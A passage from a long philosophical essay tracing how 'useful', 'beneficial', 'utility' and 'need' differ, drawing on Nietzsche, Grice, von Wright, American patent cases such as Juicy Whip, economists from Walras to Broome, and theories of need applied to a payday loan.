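Some nineteenth-century writers went further than Hume and derived the idea of "good" from usefulness. Friedrich Nietzsche attacked them in the first essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). According to the theory he describes, people originally praised unselfish acts because the acts were useful to them. Later they forgot the reason but kept praising such acts out of habit, and came to think the acts were good in themselves. Nietzsche calls the theory's supporters "English psychologists", though his main target, Paul Rée, was German.

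Nietzsche objects that nobody could forget that kindness is useful, since people experience its usefulness every day. This is a good objection to the theory that people first called kindness good because it was useful and then forgot the reason. But as Nietzsche admits, it doesn't apply to Herbert Spencer's version, in which the word "good" sums up what mankind has found useful and nobody needs to have forgotten anything.

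Nietzsche's historical objection applies to both versions. He says that the word "good" came from powerful nobles, not from people who received kindness. The nobles first applied it to themselves to mark their distance from common people, and in his view usefulness had nothing to do with it. As evidence, he points out that the German *schlecht* ("bad") is the same word as *schlicht* ("plain") and once described the common man.

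Some of Nietzsche's other etymologies are guesses. He suggests that *gut*, "good", meant "godlike" and was the same word as the name of the Goths. Linguists usually trace it, along with the English "good", to a root meaning to join or fit, which is nearer to "suitable" than to "noble". He also explains the Latin *bonus* as "warrior", but a warrior was presumably useful to his companions. The origin of a word doesn't settle what people mean by it now; "nice", for example, once meant "foolish". Nietzsche is more convincing when he insists that people can admire things for reasons other than usefulness. They admire rank, daring and style without asking what they are for, so "good" need not mean "useful".

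### Ends and users left unsaid

In present-day speech, a complete claim that something is useful has the form "X is useful to person P for reaching end E", but speakers often leave out both P and E. A cook who says "That's a useful knife" doesn't say who it is useful to or for what.

Taken literally, the cook's remark that the knife is useful leaves open who it is useful to and for what. It would then be almost uninformative, because nearly everything is useful to somebody for something. A brick, for example, is useful for breaking windows. A hearer who assumes that the cook is trying to tell her something will therefore look for a particular user and purpose. She will choose ones that she and the cook can both be expected to have in mind, such as preparing food in that kitchen, and both will usually accept that purpose. She then takes the cook to mean that the knife helps with something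 she approves of, so she thinks well of the knife.

The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "conversational implicature" for a suggestion that hearers work out in this way. A speaker can cancel such a suggestion without contradicting himself. For example, a host who says that some of the guests have left suggests that others are still there, but he can add, "In fact, they all have."

A rival explanation is that approval is part of the word's meaning. Some words both describe and evaluate. Calling a man cruel, for example, describes how he treats others and condemns him for it. Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). If "useful" were a thick term, anyone who called a thing useful while seeing no good in it would be misusing the word, much as Cicero thought. Jeremy Bentham included approval in his definition of utility, and some American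 courts read it into "useful" in patent law, but neither fact establishes what the word means in ordinary speech.

In *Confusion of Tongues* (2014), Stephen Finlay argues that "good" is itself relative to an end. To call something good is, roughly, to say that it makes some end more likely, as an umbrella is good for staying dry. When people call something good without naming an end, they still have one in mind, and in moral talk they speak as if everyone shared it. If Finlay is right, "good" works in much the same way as "useful", which would help explain why "useful" sounds like praise. He still needs something like Grice's account to explain the approval, since a speaker can say that a thing makes an end more likely without wanting that end.

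### Cancelling the approval

A detective could truthfully say "Arsenic is useful for poisoning people" without approving of arsenic or of poisoners. By contrast, if he said, "The killer was cruel, though I see nothing wrong with that," his colleagues would wonder whether he knew what "cruel" means. The sentence about arsenic is not a full test, however, because it states the bad purpose at once. The hearer has no chance to imagine a better purpose, so the speaker has no suggestion of one to cancel.

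A better test is the sentence "It was a useful invention, and a harmful one". The speaker doesn't say what the invention was useful for, and then discourages approval by calling it harmful, but he doesn't contradict himself. People could fairly say this of leaded petrol, which stopped engines from knocking and poisoned the air.

A defender of the thick account could reply that "useful" expresses only limited approval. The speaker would then be saying that the invention has something for it and something against it, just as one might call a man generous and vain. But a speaker can also withdraw approval altogether without contradiction, as in "The thumbscrew was useful to interrogators, and there is nothing to be said for it". Without the words "to interrogators", the sentence is jarring, as we would expect if "useful" only suggests approval, because the hearer has already imagined some respectable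 use for a thumbscrew and has to go back and find another. If approval were part of the meaning, naming the user should not remove it. An officer who says "That bridge is useful to the enemy, so blow it up" even gives the bridge's usefulness as the reason for destroying it.

"Good" passes some of these tests and does less well on others. "Arsenic is good for poisoning people" expresses no more moral approval than the version with "useful", as Finlay would expect. But "It was a good invention, and a harmful one" sounds odder than the same sentence with "useful". Finlay could say that people who call something simply good usually have wider ends in mind, such as everyone's welfare. His critics would answer that someone who calls torture bad doesn't mean that it is bad for some purpose. Both sides of this dispute about "good" can accept that "useful" merely suggests approval, and that the speaker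 can take the suggestion back.

Calling something useful can persuade people that it is beneficial, even though the word only suggests this. If a company advertises that nine out of ten customers found its product useful, it has not claimed that the product did them any good, but many readers will assume that it did, and the company has no reason to correct them.

### Why "beneficial" has more moral weight

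"Beneficial" leaves less for the hearer to fill in than "useful" does, because the end is always some being's welfare and the hearer only needs to know whose. Like "useful", it expresses no approval when the speaker doesn't want that being to benefit. A gardener who says that the mild winter was beneficial to the slugs is complaining. When the speaker doesn't say who benefits, hearers generally assume that people do. If Hume is right, nearly everyone cares at least a little about other people's welfare, and so has some reason to approve of what is beneficial, whether or not they share anybody's plans.

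Von Wright's first account of moral goodness rests on this notion. It holds that a good act benefits some being and harms none. The full definition, which Jakola quotes, adds that an act is morally bad if it harms even one being. Jakola explains that von Wright thought the basic concepts of ethics were still "in search of a meaning" and that a philosopher could propose one, so he was not simply recording how people speak.

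Von Wright's definition would be much less plausible if "useful" replaced "beneficial". An act would then be morally good whenever it helped someone achieve an end without hindering anyone else's. A shopkeeper who sold brandy to a lonely man drinking himself to death would be acting well, provided the man wanted only the brandy. On von Wright's definition, the sale is morally bad because it harms the man.

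His definition is also very strict, since any harm makes an act bad, however much good it does. Under it, a council that saves a town by building a flood wall across a farmer's meadow acts badly if the wall harms the farmer. Cicero considered a similar standard for people, that a good man helps everyone he can and harms no one, and remarked that such a man would not be easy to find.

People who agree on the definition may still disagree about whether an act does harm. The merchant's grain does the Rhodians good, but it is less clear whether his silence harms them. They are better off than if he had stayed in Alexandria and worse off than if he had told them about the other ships. Diogenes seems to compare their position with what it would have been if the merchant had stayed away, since he has the merchant ask whom he has wronged. Antipater compares it with what it would have been if the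 merchant had spoken.

### Useful people

Hume thought that no praise of a man was higher than showing how useful he had been to the public. In a note he answers a possible objection, that a useful tool would then be virtuous too. He says that people feel esteem and affection for a useful person but only weak approval for a useful object, just as they can admire an object's colour and proportions without falling in love with it. He thinks it is only a quirk of language that people speak of the "virtues" of herbs and minerals.

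Smith thought we must have a better reason for praising a man than the usefulness for which we commend a chest of drawers. He agreed that the virtues are always useful or agreeable to somebody, but denied that people first admire them for this. People admired higher mathematics before they knew of any use for it, and its defenders began to stress its usefulness only when people with no taste for it called it useless. People admire a soldier who dies to save his officer because he put another man's life before his own, and most of them are not thinking of the officer's value to the army.

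Smith also imagines a man who grows up without human company. The man might look on his own prudence with the satisfaction he would take in a well-made machine, but he would feel neither triumph nor shame, because those feelings depend on the thought of someone else's judgment. Hume concedes much of this in his note. If people feel something quite different for a useful person and a useful tool, usefulness alone cannot explain the difference.

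Calling a person useless is more dangerous. Cicero asks whether a wise man who is starving may take bread from a "perfectly useless" member of society. He answers that the wise man may not do it for his own sake, but may do it if staying alive would let him greatly serve the community. He warns that self-love must not turn this into a pretext for wrongdoing. The warning is sensible but probably not enough, since the starving man himself would be deciding who is useful.

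Immanuel Kant gave a reason for rejecting such comparisons in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He says that a thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, and dignity if nothing can. Skill and diligence in work have a market price, whereas keeping one's promises and being kind on principle have an inner worth. Kant ascribes dignity to morality, and to human beings because they are capable of it.

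In Kant's distinction between price and dignity, usefulness belongs with price, because something else could always serve the same end. An employer who wants her accounts done can replace one useful clerk with another and still get everything she wanted. Kant accepted that people use one another's services, as long as they do not treat a person merely as a means, so it is no insult to call a plumber useful. But the case is different when usefulness is the only reason a speaker gives for valuing somebody. If a son says that his mother should go on living with the family because she is so useful with the children, his reason will no longer apply when the children grow up.

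## How patent law and economics defined "useful"

Lawyers and economists have had to define "useful" more precisely than ordinary speakers do, because American law allows patents only on useful inventions and nineteenth-century economists built a theory of prices on usefulness. Both professions therefore had to decide whether something harmful can be useful, and both changed their answer from no to yes.

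### Story's instructions to two juries

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. The Patent Act of 1793 allowed patents for "new and useful" machines and processes, but Congress didn't define "useful". Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who also tried cases in Massachusetts, explained the word to two juries in 1817.

*Lowell v. Lewis* was a dispute over a pump patented by Jacob Perkins. The pump lacked the box that took up space inside ordinary pumps, so more water could pass through. It was mainly good for moving a lot of water quickly when there were plenty of people to work it. Francis C. Lowell, who had acquired the patent, sued Winslow Lewis for selling a similar pump. Lewis argued that the Perkins pump was not useful in the legal sense unless it was better than existing pumps for ordinary purposes.

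Story told the jury that Lewis was wrong. The word "useful" appeared only in passing in the Act, and none of the sections on defeating a patent mentioned general utility. He said the law required only that an invention not be frivolous or harmful to the "well-being, good policy, or sound morals of society". Congress had used the word to exclude what was mischievous or immoral. Nobody could patent, he said, a new way to poison people, promote debauchery or make private assassination easier. If an invention passed this test, how useful it was mattered to the patent's owner but not to the public, because people would ignore an invention of little use.

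The second case, *Bedford v. Hunt*, concerned a method of making boots and shoes. The defendants said the method had not worked as expected and that shoemakers had largely given it up. Story replied that an invention is useful if people can apply it to "some beneficial use in society", and that the degree of its utility does not matter in law. He had no doubt the method was useful. The defendants still won because the method also had to be new, and they had evidence that people had made such shoes many years earlier.

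Story's two explanations differ slightly. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, summarises *Lowell v. Lewis* as counting as useful anything that was not detrimental to society. That is a low standard because, as von Wright pointed out, a thing can be harmless without doing any good. *Bedford v. Hunt* seems to set a slightly higher standard by requiring some beneficial use. But one such use may be enough, so the inventor of a new pistol could point to self-defence even if most buyers wanted it for robbery.

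Neither standard required a jury to decide whether an invention would do more good than harm. So a patent was not evidence that an invention was beneficial on the whole, even when American judges read a moral condition into "useful".

Story relied on buyers to ignore inventions of little use, which was sensible for pumps and boots. But buyers would not eliminate a harmful invention that worked, because some people would buy a reliable new poison. A judge therefore has good reason to leave the degree of usefulness to the market, but not the question of harm.

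### Gambling machines and a drinks dispenser

Federal courts later used Story's principle against gambling. In *National Automatic Device Co. v. Lloyd* (1889), a court refused to uphold a patent on a toy racecourse that people in saloons used for betting. Courts struck down patents on other gambling devices in 1897 and 1922. Some judges applied the principle more narrowly. In *Fuller v. Berger* (1903), the court upheld a patent on a device for detecting false coins. The device's makers had put it into gambling machines, but the court reasoned that it could work equally well in a machine with an innocent purpose.

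By 1977, when the Patent Office's appeal board decided *In re Murphy*, gambling was no longer a ground for refusing a patent. The wording of the requirement had hardly changed, but many more Americans now accepted gambling, and several states ran lotteries. This is a difficulty for any test of usefulness that depends on "sound morals", because a change in public opinion doesn't make a slot machine work better or do less harm to a compulsive gambler.

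The moral reading of "useful" came up in a different kind of case in *Juicy Whip v. Orange Bang*, which the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, decided in August 1999. Juicy Whip made a drink machine that kept syrup and water apart until somebody ordered. A transparent bowl on top seemed to hold the drink on sale. As Chitrao explains, customers would believe their drink came from the bowl, when it came from a separate, hidden apparatus. Juicy Whip sued a competitor, Orange Bang, for infringing its patent, and Orange Bang responded that the invention was not useful.

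The trial court agreed with Orange Bang because the machine was designed to increase sales by deceiving people. Juicy Whip had argued that the bowl gave customers an accurate picture of the drink and spared shopkeepers the work of cleaning a real display bowl. The court replied that these advantages depended on the deception. It also relied on two older cases, one about a process that gave tobacco leaves the spots smokers took as a sign of quality, and the other about a manufacturer that put a false seam on seamless stockings.

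The Federal Circuit reversed the decision. It held that an invention is useful if it can provide "some identifiable benefit", and that making one product look like another is such a benefit. Its examples were cubic zirconia, which imitates diamond, and imitation leather. Inventors had also patented ways of making laminated flooring that looks like wood and of putting grill marks on food without grilling it. The court said that much of the value of these products comes from appearing to be something they are not.

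The comparison with imitation leather is not very convincing. People who buy an imitation leather sofa usually know what it is, though their guests may not, whereas the drinks machine misleads customers when they buy. But the harm is small, since they get a drink like the one in the bowl. The court's decision doesn't depend on the comparison, because the machine is useful to the shopkeeper whether or not customers know how it works.

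The court used the word "benefit", but it described something closer to usefulness in von Wright's sense. It didn't ask whether the machine improved anyone's life, including the shopkeeper's. An invention that served a seller's purpose could meet the same standard even if it seriously harmed buyers.

### Where the moral question went

The Federal Circuit said that Congress had not made patent judges responsible for policing deception, and that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Food and Drug Administration protect people from fraud in the sale of food. It did not say that deception was acceptable. Congress could also exclude particular inventions from patents, as it had with inventions "useful solely" in connection with atomic weapons. Congress evidently accepted in that law that an invention for an atomic weapon can be useful, and refused to protect it for another reason.

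A practical argument for leaving harmful inventions to legislatures rather than patent law is that a patent only lets its owner stop others from using an invention; it does not give the owner permission to use it. If a court strikes down the patent on a dangerous device, the device remains as legal as before and competitors can copy it. To protect the public, a legislature has to restrict the device itself. The opposing argument is that patents reward inventors, so refusing them for harmful inventions could discourage people from inventing such things.

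American law has changed little since *Juicy Whip*. The Patent Office instructs examiners in its manual not to reject an invention for lack of utility on the ground that it is frivolous, fraudulent or against public policy. Later courts have continued to quote the "identifiable benefit" test, as in *In re Depomed Patent Litigation*. But the Federal Circuit never formally rejected Story's principle, observing only that courts had not applied it broadly in recent years. In 2011, Congress expressly barred patents on claims that cover a human organism.

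European patent law separates usefulness from morality. Under the European Patent Convention, an invention must be capable of industrial application, meaning that some kind of industry can make or use it. Article 53(a) separately bars a patent if exploiting the invention commercially would be contrary to morality or "ordre public", roughly the basic order of society. A national law prohibiting the invention is not enough by itself to exclude it.

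The European Patent Office applied this provision to the oncomouse, which Harvard researchers had genetically altered to develop cancer. Its examiners weighed the animals' suffering and possible risks to the environment against the mouse's value for medical research, and granted a patent in 1992. The American office had granted one in 1988 without weighing harms against benefits. A European examiner can accept that an invention is useful and still refuse a patent because of its effects, without having to call an efficient poison useless, as Story did.

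### Bentham's definition of utility

In economics, the argument was about the word "utility". Broome (1991), in *Utility*, points out that in plain English the word means usefulness. Jeremy Bentham narrowed it to one kind of usefulness, an object's tendency to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness" or to prevent their opposites. He treated these words as equivalent in this context.

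Bentham's definition also refers to "the party whose interest is considered", so the speaker must answer Hume's question of whose interest is served. Once the speaker names someone, utility in Bentham's sense is what von Wright would call benefit, at least if Bentham is right that a person's good is happiness. A bottle of brandy has utility for a man drinking himself to death only if it tends to make his life happier, and his buying it every evening does not show that it does.

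*Utility*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as Broome's article, reports that Bentham used "utility" both for a quality of objects and for his principle that society should aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Late in life he called it "an unfortunately chosen word".

### Why economists stopped asking about benefit

Economists were interested in utility because they wanted to explain prices. One old puzzle was that water is far more useful than diamonds but costs far less. They solved it by looking at what one more unit adds. Somebody with a full well would die without water but has little use for another bucket, so they will pay very little for it. Economists came to call what the last unit adds its marginal utility.

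In 1871, the English economist William Stanley Jevons changed the meaning of "utility" from a quality of a thing to the pleasure a person gets from it, together with the pain it prevents. *Utility* (the encyclopedia entry) describes this as a permanent and unnecessary source of confusion. William Forster Lloyd had already explained why value varies in 1833 without redefining any words. He said that corn is equally useful in a famine and after a good harvest, but that its value, "a feeling of the mind", changes.

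A theory of prices has to cover everything that people will pay for, including things that hurt them. The French economist Léon Walras openly accepted this. He called a thing useful if it could satisfy a want, and treated the necessary, the agreeable and the superfluous as differing only in how useful they were. He gave the example of a drug wanted by a doctor to cure a patient and by a murderer to kill his family. Walras held that the drug was useful to both, and might even be more useful to the murderer. He said the difference between their purposes was very serious from other points of view but irrelevant to his own.

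Walras and Story reached opposite conclusions about poison because they used the word "useful" for different purposes. Story was deciding which inventors deserved legal protection, so he had reason to care what their inventions were for. Walras was explaining what people will pay, and a chemist who doesn't know a customer's plans will charge a murderer the same price as a doctor. Walras's definition is fine as long as readers remember that something can be useful in his sense without making anyone better off.

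### Ophelimity and wantability

In 1896 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto introduced the word "ophelimity" for a thing's power to satisfy a need or desire, whether legitimate or not. Mornati (2013), in *Autour de Pareto*, explains that Pareto kept "utility" for a thing's power to do objective good, for example to a person's health or intellectual development. Pareto's example was morphine, which isn't useful to an addict in the ordinary sense because it harms him, but has ophelimity for him because it satisfies one of his wants.

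Pareto's distinction between what satisfies a want and what is beneficial was a good one, but "ophelimity" was a strange name for the first. The word comes from *ōphelimos* ("beneficial"), which Socrates uses in the *Hippias Major* for what is useful for good. A reader who knew Greek would have expected "ophelimity" to mean benefit and "utility" to mean the satisfaction of any want, good or bad.

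The American economist Irving Fisher had a similar aim. In his doctoral thesis, *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices*, he traced the idea of utility to people's observed preferences and decisions. He thought economists did not need to take sides on whether pleasure and pain alone determine what people do. In *Is "Utility" the Most Suitable Term for the Concept It is Used to Denote?*, Fisher (1918) then argued for a new word. Beginners and the general public, he wrote, found it hard to call an overcoat no more useful than a necklace, or a grindstone no more useful than a roulette wheel. Economists also had to discuss "the marginal utility of a public utility", such as a waterworks, where the first "utility" might mean only how highly local politicians valued the waterworks.

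Fisher had used "desirability" in most of his books but was no longer happy with it, because people tend to call something desirable only if others ought to want it. Economists who used the term had to call whiskey and prostitution desirable. He proposed "wantability", the capacity of a thing to be wanted, with a unit called the "wantab". He hoped economists would one day measure wants statistically, and he asked his colleagues whether they approved of the new terms.

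Economists kept "utility", and Fisher himself soon lost interest in "wantability". In a footnote to a later paper in *Economic essays*, he listed nine terms they had used or proposed and said he preferred the plain word "want", but he still put "marginal utility" in the paper's title.

Fisher had already given one reason why Pareto's word failed. A newly coined word has no misleading associations, but it has no helpful ones either, so readers have little reason to give up a word they know. Economists also didn't need a new word for their calculations, because the name of the quantity *u* doesn't affect the result. The old word might mislead readers outside economics, but they had no say in the terminology.

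Some economists later forgot why Pareto had introduced his new word. Rasmusen (2001) quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who presumed that Pareto wanted to avoid suggesting that utility is a measurable quantity. But Pareto had introduced the word ten years before the book Arrow cites, and used it to distinguish what people want from what benefits them.

### From an amount to a ranking

Pareto also helped remove pleasure from the concept of utility. An indifference curve connects combinations of goods among which a person has no preference, such as four apples and two pears or three apples and four pears. *Pareto's Contribution to Utility Theory* quotes a note in which Pareto explains that Francis Edgeworth had assumed that utility exists and deduced the curves from it. Pareto instead took the curves as facts and found that he could explain how markets reach equilibrium without ophelimity.

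Most economists adopted this approach in the 1930s. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2024), traces how the meaning of "utility" moved from usefulness to satisfaction and then to an ordering of preferences. In this last sense, a utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, so that

u(A) > u(B) if and only if the person prefers A to B.

When economists assign utilities to a person's options, only the order of the numbers matters. If a woman prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, an economist can give the drinks utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or of 100, 2 and 1. Both sets describe the same preferences, and the 100 doesn't mean that she enjoys tea more.

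Ng compares the change to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied behaviour and refused to discuss thoughts or feelings. In both cases, researchers wanted to rely on what they could observe. An economist can watch someone choose tea but can't see how much she enjoys it. The drawback is that the numbers no longer indicate how well her life is going, unless the economist assumes a connection between her preferences and her welfare.

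Economists often assume, without mentioning it, that satisfying people's wants makes them better off. Ng defines "Pareto optimality" as a situation in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. But Mornati shows that Pareto developed the idea for ophelimity, his term for the power to satisfy wants, so he described a situation in which nobody's wants can be better satisfied without leaving someone else's less satisfied. These situations differ if people want things that are bad for them. A town in which every smoker has all the cigarettes he wants at the going price may be optimal in Pareto's sense, although many of the smokers would be better off with fewer. Ng says in a note that he ignores such differences between preference and welfare for simplicity.

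### Choice, utility and being better off

Friedman, in *The Ambiguity of "Utility"*, contrasts the two meanings of "utility" that survive today. For Bentham, utility was roughly happiness, and people ought to produce as much of it as they can. For a modern economist, a person's utility function describes what they will choose. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, finds both meanings within economics. Economists who study consumers or games use "utility" to represent preferences. Those who assess policies often add up people's "utilities" to judge how good the result is, and in that use the word has to mean something like well-being.

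The double meaning makes it easy to argue badly. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, says that he brushes his teeth thoroughly twice a day because he thinks it is good for them, but that his dentist has begun to hint that it wears them out. Suppose a woman has the same habit, and an economist reasons as follows:

1. She chose thorough brushing over a quick brush.
2. So thorough brushing has more utility for her.
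3. So she is better off with thorough brushing.

If "utility" represents her preferences, the second line follows from the first, as long as her choice shows what she prefers. But the third line doesn't follow, because she may be damaging her teeth. If "utility" means her welfare, the third line follows from the second, but the second doesn't follow from the first. No single meaning makes both steps valid, and the argument seems sound only because the reader changes the meaning halfway through.

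An economist could repair the argument by adding the premise that people choose what is best for them. This may often be true, and experiments can test how closely people's choices track their welfare, but Hausman and McPherson gave reasons to doubt it. Once the economist states this premise, the argument can go directly from the woman's choice to her welfare without the word "utility".

Broome thinks liberal politics makes the mistake more attractive. Many economists believe people should be free to make their own choices, and he sympathises with them. But that belief, like Mill's conclusion, is about who should decide. Someone can agree with the dentist and still defend the woman's right to brush her teeth as she likes.

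Broome finds a more serious confusion in the economics of risk. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between gambles meet certain conditions, an economist can assign utilities to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. These utilities contain more information than a ranking, because the sizes of the gaps between them matter too. Some economists, including John Harsanyi, concluded that these utilities measure how good each outcome is for the person.

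Ann's utilities may partly measure her attitude to risk, rather than only her well-being. Suppose she could have a life containing 0, 1 or 4 units of well-being. She is cautious, and would be equally happy with 1 unit for certain or an even chance of 0 or 4. Her utilities could then be 0, 1 and 2, since the average of 0 and 2 is 1. By these figures, moving from 1 unit to 4 benefits her only as much as moving from 0 to 1, when it actually benefits her three times as much.

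Bob could have the same three lives, but he doesn't mind risk, so his utilities are 0, 1 and 4. An official who read the utilities as well-being would think that moving Bob from 1 unit to 4 did three times as much good as moving Ann. If the official could help only one of them, Bob would get the help because he is more willing to gamble. Arrow had warned in 1951 that using these utilities as a guide to welfare would let people's taste for gambling decide how society distributes its income.

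Broome accepts that Harsanyi's own work provides a better argument for reading such utilities as well-being, but says that Harsanyi relied on what he took the word "utility" to mean. Philosophers have since picked up from economists the habit of calling a person's good "utility". Broome advises both groups to stop, since English already has "good", "well-being" and "benefit".

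## Felt needs and considered welfare

According to step 3 of the argument, what serves people's ends promotes their welfare. This claim has clear exceptions, such as the lonely man who wants brandy and is drinking himself to death. Testing it in less obvious cases requires an account of what is good for a person that doesn't just restate what she currently wants. Philosophers have looked for one mainly in people's needs and in what people would want if they knew more.

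### Wants, felt needs and needs

A man with a toothache may believe he needs a dentist and still not want to go. His belief is a felt need, and it can be false. If the pain comes from his sinuses, he needs some other treatment.

Social services have to decide whose needs to meet. Bradshaw (1972) found in *A taxonomy of social need* that administrators and researchers measured need in four ways. "Normative need" is what experts say people need. They set a standard, such as the British Medical Association's standard for an adequate diet, and count everyone who falls below it. "Felt need" is what people say they need when a survey asks them. "Expressed need" is felt need that people have acted on by asking for a service, for example by joining a waiting list. People have a "comparative need" if they don't receive a service but have the same characteristics as those who do.

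These measures often conflict. Public health experts thought people needed fluoride in their water long before the public felt any need for it. Health visitors called on new mothers who neither wanted nor asked for a visit. Patients felt a need for the less essential kinds of cosmetic surgery, asked for it and got it, while experts denied that the patients needed it. Bradshaw adds that the experts' judgment may have been the inappropriate one.

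Bradshaw thought felt need was an inadequate measure by itself. People understate their needs when they don't know that a service exists or don't like to admit that they can no longer manage alone. Others may ask for help they could do without. Because the errors go in both directions, reducing every stated need would not correct a survey. The example of the man with toothache also shows that Bradshaw was wrong to equate felt need with want.

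Step 1 of the argument often rests on sales figures, which measure expressed need, and only among people who can pay. But expert standards are not a neutral check on these figures. Bradshaw warned that experts disagree, that their standards change with the values of their society, and that critics may accuse experts of paternalism for applying middle-class norms to working-class families.

### Needing something to avoid harm

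A borrower who says "I need $300 by Friday" may mean only that she can't carry out her plan without it. An arsonist needs matches in the same sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, the political philosopher Brian Barry thought every claim of need was like this, in that the speaker always has a further end in mind and only that end matters. Wiggins replied that "need" has another sense, in which the word's meaning already fixes the purpose as avoiding harm. If a parent says the baby needs a clean nappy, it would be bizarre to ask what for.

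These senses differ much as usefulness and benefit do. People easily mistake one sense for the other, so a company that says its customers need its product can seem to be talking about their welfare when it is only talking about their plans.

On Wiggins's account, roughly, a person needs something if she comes to harm in every realistic future in which she goes without it. Colton (2023) argues in *To Have a Need* that this gives the wrong answer in several cases. Suppose someone wakes up at sunset in the desert, wearing shorts and a T-shirt. A campfire would save her, and so would warm clothes or a dune buggy. People would ordinarily say she needs each of these, but Wiggins's account implies only that she needs something to keep her warm or take her to safety. It also implies that a patient needs to skip tomorrow's painful dental appointment, because tomorrow she avoids harm only if she skips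 it. And it implies that people don't need seat belts, since many who don't wear one never crash.

Colton proposes instead that someone needs a thing if her life would go worse, in a particular way, without it than with it. For protection against a risk, such as a seat belt, Colton compares the expected quality of her life with and without it. To be needed, a thing must also bring her life closer to going well, so a person whose life is already going well doesn't need a holiday home, however much she wants one.

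A borrower who faces eviction needs money, whether we judge by her felt needs or by her considered welfare. Whether she needs a payday loan depends on her alternatives. If her family would have lent her the money, as the families of some of the borrowers Pew studied eventually did, she may have felt that she needed the loan when she only needed money for rent.

### Marcuse's false needs

In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), the German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse made a much broader attack on felt needs. He argued that advanced industrial societies keep people comfortable and unfree. He distinguished true needs from false ones, which are "superimposed upon the individual by particular social interests in his repression" and which perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. In his view, the false needs include most of the usual needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements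 suggest. Satisfying them may be very pleasant, but he called the result "euphoria in unhappiness" if the pleasure stops people from seeing what is wrong with their society.

If Marcuse was right, step 3 fails for much of what people buy. A customer's contentment would not be evidence that she had benefited, and it might even be part of the harm.

Marcuse supported his charge that some needs are false by claiming that society has always shaped human needs above the biological level. He wrote that people come to feel something as a need when it suits the prevailing institutions. This is probably true of many needs, but it can't separate the false ones from the rest, because people also learn from others to love chamber music. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the same point in 1961 in reply to John Kenneth Galbraith, who had argued that producers create the wants they satisfy. New technology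 can also create real needs. Human and Watkins (2022) think that AI systems are already creating needs that earlier generations didn't have. If employers advertise jobs only online, a job-seeker without internet access is worse off, no matter who caused the change.

A more serious objection is that the idea of false needs lets critics overrule everyone else. When people say they are happy with what they have, the critic can treat their answer as a sign of indoctrination. Marcuse saw this danger, and said that no tribunal could justly decide which needs people should have and that individuals must finally decide for themselves. But he added that they can do so only when they are free, and that the answer they give while others indoctrinate and manipulate them is not their own. In practice, this returns the decision to the critic, who has to judge whether people are free yet.

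People can be content because someone has manipulated them, so the charge may sometimes be true. But a fair critic should be able to name something the users don't know and show that it would change their minds. For example, a critic could cite evidence about cancer that a cigarette company hid from smokers, but disliking other people's amusements isn't enough.

### Von Wright's test

Von Wright judges whether something benefits a person by what that person would prefer with full knowledge. He sets out this four-step test in "The Good of Man", the fifth chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness*.

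1. Take a thing X that a person doesn't yet have. Add everything she must go through to get it and everything that would follow from having it. Call these causes and consequences C, so that the whole is X+C.
2. Do the same for going without X. This can also require effort and have consequences, C′, so the alternative is not-X+C′.
3. Suppose that she knows all these causes and consequences, and ask which whole she would prefer.
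4. If she would prefer X+C, then X is beneficial to her. If she would prefer not-X+C′, it is harmful. If she would have no preference, it is neither.

A thing can be beneficial even if nobody would want it apart from its consequences. A filling is unpleasant in itself, but most people would choose a filling and years without toothache over no filling and an abscess. Von Wright calls the unwanted things that come with a good its "price", and he includes both what a person does to get the good and what she suffers afterwards, such as a hangover after an evening's drinking.

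The choice is hypothetical, because nobody knows all the consequences. Von Wright uses it to distinguish a person's real good from her apparent good, which is what she or others judge to be good for her given what they know. A thing can therefore benefit someone who thinks it useless, or harm someone who is grateful for it.

The test still depends on the person's own preferences. Von Wright imagines an experienced man who warns a rash one that following his impulses will make him miserable. If illness and poverty follow, as predicted, but the rash man accepts them cheerfully, then the warning was wrong about his happiness, even if the same consequences would have made most people miserable. An adviser has to get both the consequences and the other person's values right.

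On this account, a person needs something if being without it would harm them. This definition is too broad because it sets no threshold for how serious the harm must be. A writer who would rather keep her favourite pen than lose it would need the pen, even if losing it hardly affected her. Colton's requirement that a needed thing bring a life closer to going well handles this case better.

### When a $300 loan is beneficial

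Suppose Dana borrows $300 for two weeks at a fee of $45. She can't repay it in time, so she renews the loan five times. She pays the fee six times, or $270 in all, and repays the $300 after twelve weeks. The price in von Wright's sense also includes her worry and whatever she went without to pay the fees.

The loan may still have been beneficial. If the landlord would otherwise have evicted her, and moving would have cost $1,200 in deposits and lost wages, Dana would choose the loan even knowing all the fees. But if he would have accepted the rent two weeks late for a $25 charge, she would choose to pay late, and the loan harmed her. The two cases differ only in C′, which people often overlook when they judge a loan by the borrower's debts.

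Dana expected to pay one $45 fee, but the loan costs her $270. If she thinks only of money, her mistake hurts her only if going without the loan would cost between those two amounts. If she borrows to avoid a $150 charge for reconnecting her electricity, she ends up $120 worse off. If she borrows to avoid the $1,200 eviction, she has made the same mistake about the price but is still right that the loan is good for her. The surprise that Pew found among borrowers is therefore not enough to show that the loans harmed them.

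Dana may care about more than money. Suppose her sister would have lent her the rent for free. Dana might still prefer to pay $270 for a loan to avoid asking her, while another borrower in the same position would think this absurd. If both would keep their preferences when fully informed, the loan benefits Dana and harms the other borrower.

A sensible decision can also fail the test. If Dana faces a one-in-four chance of the $1,200 eviction, her expected loss is $300, slightly more than the fees, so borrowing is reasonable if she considers only average costs. But if the landlord would have let the matter drop, she would have been better off without the loan, just as a homeowner would have been better off without fire insurance in a year without a fire. Von Wright could accept this, since he was defining what is beneficial, not what is reasonable to choose. Colton's account, which uses expected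 quality of life, better explains why people say they need insurance.

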